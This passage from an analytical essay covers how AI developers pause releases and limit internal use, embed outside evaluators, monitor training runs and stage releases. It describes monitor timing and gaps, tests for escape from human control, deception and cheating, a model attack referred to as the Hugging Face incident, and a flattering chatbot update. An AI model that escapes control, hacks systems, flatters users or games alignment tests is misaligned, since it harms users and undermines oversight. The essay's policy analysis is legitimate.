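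In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei describes two separate steps, a pause on general release and limits on internal use. Anthropic postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Amodei does not name the models in that passage or say how long either step lasted, and CyberScoop seems to have applied the six weeks to both.

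Pausing a release keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, and limiting internal use reduces the damage it could do inside the company. Delaying pretraining doesn't give testers more time with existing models, but the model they test later may be better protected.

Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will set back dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, so the delay could still be useful even if it sets back dangerous abilities very little.

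A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a trick. People outside the company can't tell from the essay alone who is right.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work at a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company as much as the model. A tester who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

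Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive embedded access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Greater access has already led to a public disagreement. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Testers with a few days of ordinary access could hardly have reached that conclusion. But METR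 published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

Readers also have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose which ones depended on the redacted evidence. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an unwelcome conclusion, but outsiders still can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

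OpenAI followed with a narrower arrangement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged "employee level" access on 12 September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. It involves four organisations:

| Organisation | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
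| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a separate test of the monitors |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with access limited to agreed subjects. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

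Mowshowitz thinks the pilot is worth having but falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn which questions it couldn't assess.

Independence is also a difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but it has chosen Accenture for embedded evaluation, a consulting firm that already has a commercial partnership to bring Claude to its clients. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's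 work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can properly audit these risks yet. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Even an evaluator with full access may therefore have to rely on judgement. Cotra also worries that private judgements will do little to develop the methods auditors need, which makes Anthropic's redactions a bigger problem than they first appear.

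Embedded evaluators seem most useful against hacking that a model does without permission, since they can inspect the monitoring and isolation meant to prevent it. They can also watch how a company's staff use a model before release. They are less useful against hacking by customers, because the pilot at OpenAI focuses on training and internal use.

The closest work on harms to people is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week review. The review covers manipulation, but none of its four assignments concerns emotional reliance, medical advice or teenagers. This omission is a choice about scope, since an outside evaluator inside OpenAI in April 2025 could have learned that the Model Behavior team had advised against the flattering GPT-4o update, and could have asked managers why they were releasing it.

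### Testing during training and before internal use

A developer can also test and monitor a model long before a version is ready to launch. After the events of the summer, OpenAI required monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it extended the rule to any work that gives tools to Astra.

The system first uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. Anything suspicious goes to slower AI investigators, which read the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

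A model could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem. That delay would still have left time to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, if OpenAI is right that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It may be too long to stop an agent that can steal a password in minutes. The system also depends partly on readable reasoning, which models rely on less and less.

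OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. A company under pressure to train faster therefore has a reason to monitor less.

Testing before internal use is a simpler precaution. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before any employee could use it, and Anthropic limited staff use of one frontier model until it had better controls. Amodei proposes that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

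Such tests can lose their value if developers also train on them. Cotra warns that companies may simply teach their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer that runs the same test every week of training and corrects the model after each failure may raise its score without making it much better aligned. An outside group with its own unpublished scenarios could help. METR's agreement with OpenAI allows it to choose its own searches and experiments within the selected training run.

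Earlier testing clearly helps guard against hacking, because a model can attack other computers while it is still in training. It can also help with some harms to people. OpenAI partly blamed the GPT-4o update's flattery on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Testing for flattery when it added that signal might have caught the problem weeks before launch. Developers could also run their existing tests on self-harm or eating disorders at several checkpoints with little extra effort. They could not measure users' dependence on the model this way, because nobody outside the company is using it yet.

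### Vetted users first

Developers can also release a model in stages, first to known customers and then to the general public. OpenAI tried this with the limited preview of GPT-5.6, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their least restricted hacking tools for approved organisations.

Staged release helps protect against hacking because it can give defenders a head start. The developer also knows who the customers are, so it can investigate strange behaviour and withdraw access. These benefits depend on how long the stage lasts. OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra's strongest hacking tools on 1 September and released the model to the public two days later. The restrictions stayed in place, but software makers outside the small group of testers had no head start on the public version's capabilities.

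The safeguards that divide the two groups also affect ordinary work. Axios reports that OpenAI warned before the launch that they might mistakenly slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running ones and ones unrelated to security. A developer will learn about such false alarms quickly once it has many users, but testing with a small group of security experts won't show how often the safeguards interrupt people in other jobs, such as accounting.

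Vetted users are even less useful for finding harms to people. A bank security team's use of a chatbot will not show how it affects a lonely teenager or someone with delusions. To find that out, a developer needs to study a random sample of ordinary users, with special protection for children, and measure more than whether they come back. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update in April 2025 included ordinary users but measured the wrong thing.

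A better trial might give a new model to 1% of users for a month and compare their sleep, friendships and time spent chatting with those of similar users on the old model. For a developer with a billion users, that would be ten million people, more than enough to detect many small effects. It would also expose all of them to any harm from the new model, so the developer would need to start with far fewer and stop early if something went wrong.

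### What waiting costs a developer

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. He says the lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A company that falls behind may lose customers, staff and the money to train its next model, possibly to a more careless rival.

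Investors can add to this pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei published his essay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), citing The Information, reports that some Anthropic investors had wanted him to tone down his warnings. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. OpenAI accounted for pressure from competitors in its Preparedness Framework, which, as revised in April 2025, allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

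The events of 2026 weaken the claim that no company can wait without falling behind. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, yet in early September it released the first model rated Critical for hacking. It gave up a flagship model at the end of that month and was selling a better one by mid-November. Anthropic accepted a delay just after it became answerable to public shareholders. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had slowed by about as much as Anthropic that autumn, so neither may have lost ground to the other.

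But that was partly luck, since the two companies had no agreement to slow down together. Both companies are also rich, and their delays were short. The delays show that a leading developer can wait a few weeks, about as long as many of the missing outside tests would take. They are little evidence of whether it could wait six months, or whether a smaller company could wait at all.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman promised embedded evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge, which offers some support for this claim. The example also shows that a rival may copy a practice in a reduced form.

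Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example pushes others to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's standards are too low. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, but thinks it has less influence that way.

### Doubts that voluntary pauses will last

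The best evidence for doubt is a change in Anthropic's own rules. The company once promised to pause development if it discovered certain abilities in its models, but it softened that language in February 2026, Axios reports. The delays in November, nine months later, show that Anthropic was still willing to wait, but the change left more of the decision to the people in charge at the time.

In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic has since accepted delays that Giansiracusa's view would not have predicted. But Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", so the two men may disagree less about Anthropic's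 direction than about how much a delay of a few weeks matters.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he favours an international agreement. He sees some value in another of Amodei's promises. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Lifland estimates that if developers kept doing this, AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive about four weeks later. Amodei suggests a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay such AI by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are highly uncertain.

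Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary restraint and proposes that the government be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. According to CyberScoop, he suggests that new legislation could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland agrees that the government should have this authority but would prefer to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. He thinks people will keep disputing whether a particular model is safe enough for as long as the science is this immature.

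In its June proposal, Anthropic recognised that a lasting pause would need the other leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that proof. For example, METR's staff could confirm whether Anthropic had stopped pretraining between November and January. But Anthropic could redact the computing records they relied on, and a company that doesn't want to slow down has no duty to admit evaluators.
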